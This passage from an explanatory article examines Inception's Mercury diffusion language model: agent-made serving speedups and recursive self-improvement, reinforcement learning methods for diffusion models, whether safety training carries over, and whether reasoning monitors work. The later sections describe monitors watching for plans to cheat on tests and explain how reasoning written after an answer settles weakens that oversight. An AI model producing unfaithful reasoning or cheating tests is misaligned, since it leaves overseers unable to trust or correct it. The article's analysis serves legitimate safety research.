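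The agents may instead have reduced the number of passes. Going from 50 passes to 43 would raise output speed by 16 per cent but could lower accuracy, so the gain is hard to judge without benchmark scores from before and after the change, which Inception does not seem to have published. The agents could also have helped train the model further to finish more tokens in each pass, as Google trained DiffusionGemma to do.

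### Is this recursive self-improvement?

Fortune (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI continually optimising its own code and training. Some researchers worry that each version might be better at designing the next, so progress could accelerate beyond human control.

Faster serving software doesn't have this effect. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't add to the model's knowledge or improve its reasoning. It lets the model make more attempts in the same time, though the time an agent spends waiting for tests and other tools reduces that gain.

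Gains of this kind also have a limit. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), agents that improve themselves usually edit their code, test the variants and keep the best. Progress slows once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. For serving software, the test is running time on a particular chip, and that time can't fall below what the chip needs to move the data and do the arithmetic.

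An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, one of Inception's investors, is closer to the strong meaning of the term. Karpathy's agent found about 20 changes to the way a small language model was trained. Fortune reports that the changes made training 11 per cent faster when applied to a larger model. Faster training can lead to a better next model, whereas faster serving mainly makes the current one quicker to use. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same system overnight on company data and reported a 19 per cent performance gain after 37 experiments.

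These results make Inception's reported 16 per cent speed gain believable, but calling a single gain "recursive self-improvement" is misleading. A stronger claim would need evidence of several rounds in which each new version of Mercury was better than the last at improving its successor.

### How diffusion models learn to follow instructions

A newly trained language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers first train it on pairs of instructions and good answers. For a diffusion model, the software leaves the instruction visible and masks only tokens in the answer, so the model learns to fill in an answer that fits the instruction. The loss is otherwise the same as before. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA this way on 4.5 million pairs.

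Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the software compares each score with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answer more probable and the others less probable.

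To do this, it needs the probability that the model assigns to each whole answer. For an autoregressive model, this is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Because the answer is already written, the network can calculate all three token probabilities in one pass.

A diffusion model can produce the tokens of the same answer in many orders. Even at one token per pass, an eight-token sentence has 40,320 possible orders, and the sentence's exact probability depends on all of them, so the software has to estimate the probability.

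### Estimating the probability of an answer

In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate the probability of an answer with little computation. Inception lists the paper, which its co-founder Aditya Grover co-wrote, among its research. The method masks the entire answer, runs the network once, and multiplies the probabilities the network gives to the actual tokens. It also hides a random 15 per cent of the prompt in each update, so the model sees slightly different versions of the same problem and can learn more from each batch of answers.

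The estimate treats the tokens as independent, so it has the same flaw as writing them all in parallel. In the earlier example with two equally likely cities, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for both "New York" and the impossible "New Diego". The true probability of "New York" is 0.5.

The method still worked in practice. Zhao and colleagues first trained LLaDA on 1,000 worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages for answers of up to 256 tokens.

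| Task | LLaDA | LLaDA after *d1* training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 19.5 | 32.0 |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 6.7 | 16.7 |

The gains are largest on the two puzzles, where LLaDA started out weak. The model was trained on similar problems in every case, so the results do not show that it became better at reasoning in general.

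Later methods improve the estimate. *DiffuCoder*, a paper from Apple, describes a method that hides part of the answer in one run of the network and the rest in a second run, so each token is hidden once, with some of the other tokens visible as context. If each run instead hid a random half of the tokens, chosen independently, a quarter of them would never be hidden and another quarter would be hidden twice, so the estimate would vary more by chance. The method raised Apple's scores on EvalPlus, a set of programming tests, by 4.4 per cent.

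*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper bound on an answer's probability when training a diffusion model against bad answers. The usual diffusion loss gives a lower bound. Raising that bound is a safe way to encourage a good answer, because the true probability must stay above it, but lowering it doesn't reliably discourage a bad answer, whose true probability could remain high. *SPG* beat earlier reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 27 points on sudoku.

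Inception has not disclosed how it trained Mercury 3 to reason, but *d1* shows that one of its founders was working on the problem by early 2025.

### Whether safety training carries over

Developers also use these two kinds of training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. An autoregressive model usually starts a refusal in its first few words, and the rest of the answer follows from them. A diffusion model may choose the words in the middle or end of its answer first, so it has to learn to refuse from any position. Several research teams have found that standard safety training protects diffusion models less reliably than developers might expect based on autoregressive models.

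Training designed for diffusion models can reduce harmful answers. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to put an end-of-text token in any blank where harmful content would otherwise appear. The training masks random parts of the answer so that the model learns to stop at any point, whatever order it fills the blanks in. On one demanding test, the rate of harmful answers fell to 1.3 per cent for LLaDA and to zero for Dream. The software can also monitor the probability of the end-of-text token and stop a harmful answer early.

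These results from small open models suggest that diffusion models can be made safer. They are not evidence about Mercury 3, because Inception has not published its safety training or any test of it.

Filters that check a model's prompts and answers should carry over to diffusion models more easily, since they work on ordinary text regardless of how it was generated. Speed need not be a problem, because even an autoregressive filter can read a whole block of text in one pass. But the filter has to run after the text is final, because a diffusion model that can revise its output might change a sentence that the filter has already approved.

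### Whether monitors can read the reasoning

Some developers use a second model to check a reasoning model's written steps for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works best when the model needs those steps to reach its answer. An autoregressive model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the answer can depend on all of that reasoning, but the written steps do not always reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

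A plain diffusion model works on the reasoning and the answer at the same time, and the answer may settle first. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that with half the usual passes, the models could already give the correct answer to up to 97 per cent of the GSM8K problems they tested and up to 99 per cent of the questions on MMLU, a general knowledge test. If a model fills in some of its reasoning after the answer has settled, that text is weaker evidence of how it reached the answer.

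Writing in blocks would restore much of the usual order. If the reasoning fills the early blocks and the answer comes in a later one, the model has to finish the reasoning before it starts the answer. Within each block, though, a conclusion could still appear before the steps meant to support it.

Diffusion could also give monitors more to read, because the software can save the unfinished text after every pass, including words that the model later replaces. At 20 finished tokens per pass, 1,500 tokens of reasoning would produce about 75 drafts. A monitor could check when the answer first appeared and whether the model removed anything suspicious, but it would have to learn to read half-finished text.

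No published test of monitors on Mercury 3's reasoning was found as of 5 December 2026. Inception has not disclosed whether the model writes in blocks or can revise its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how closely its written steps follow the order in which it reaches an answer.
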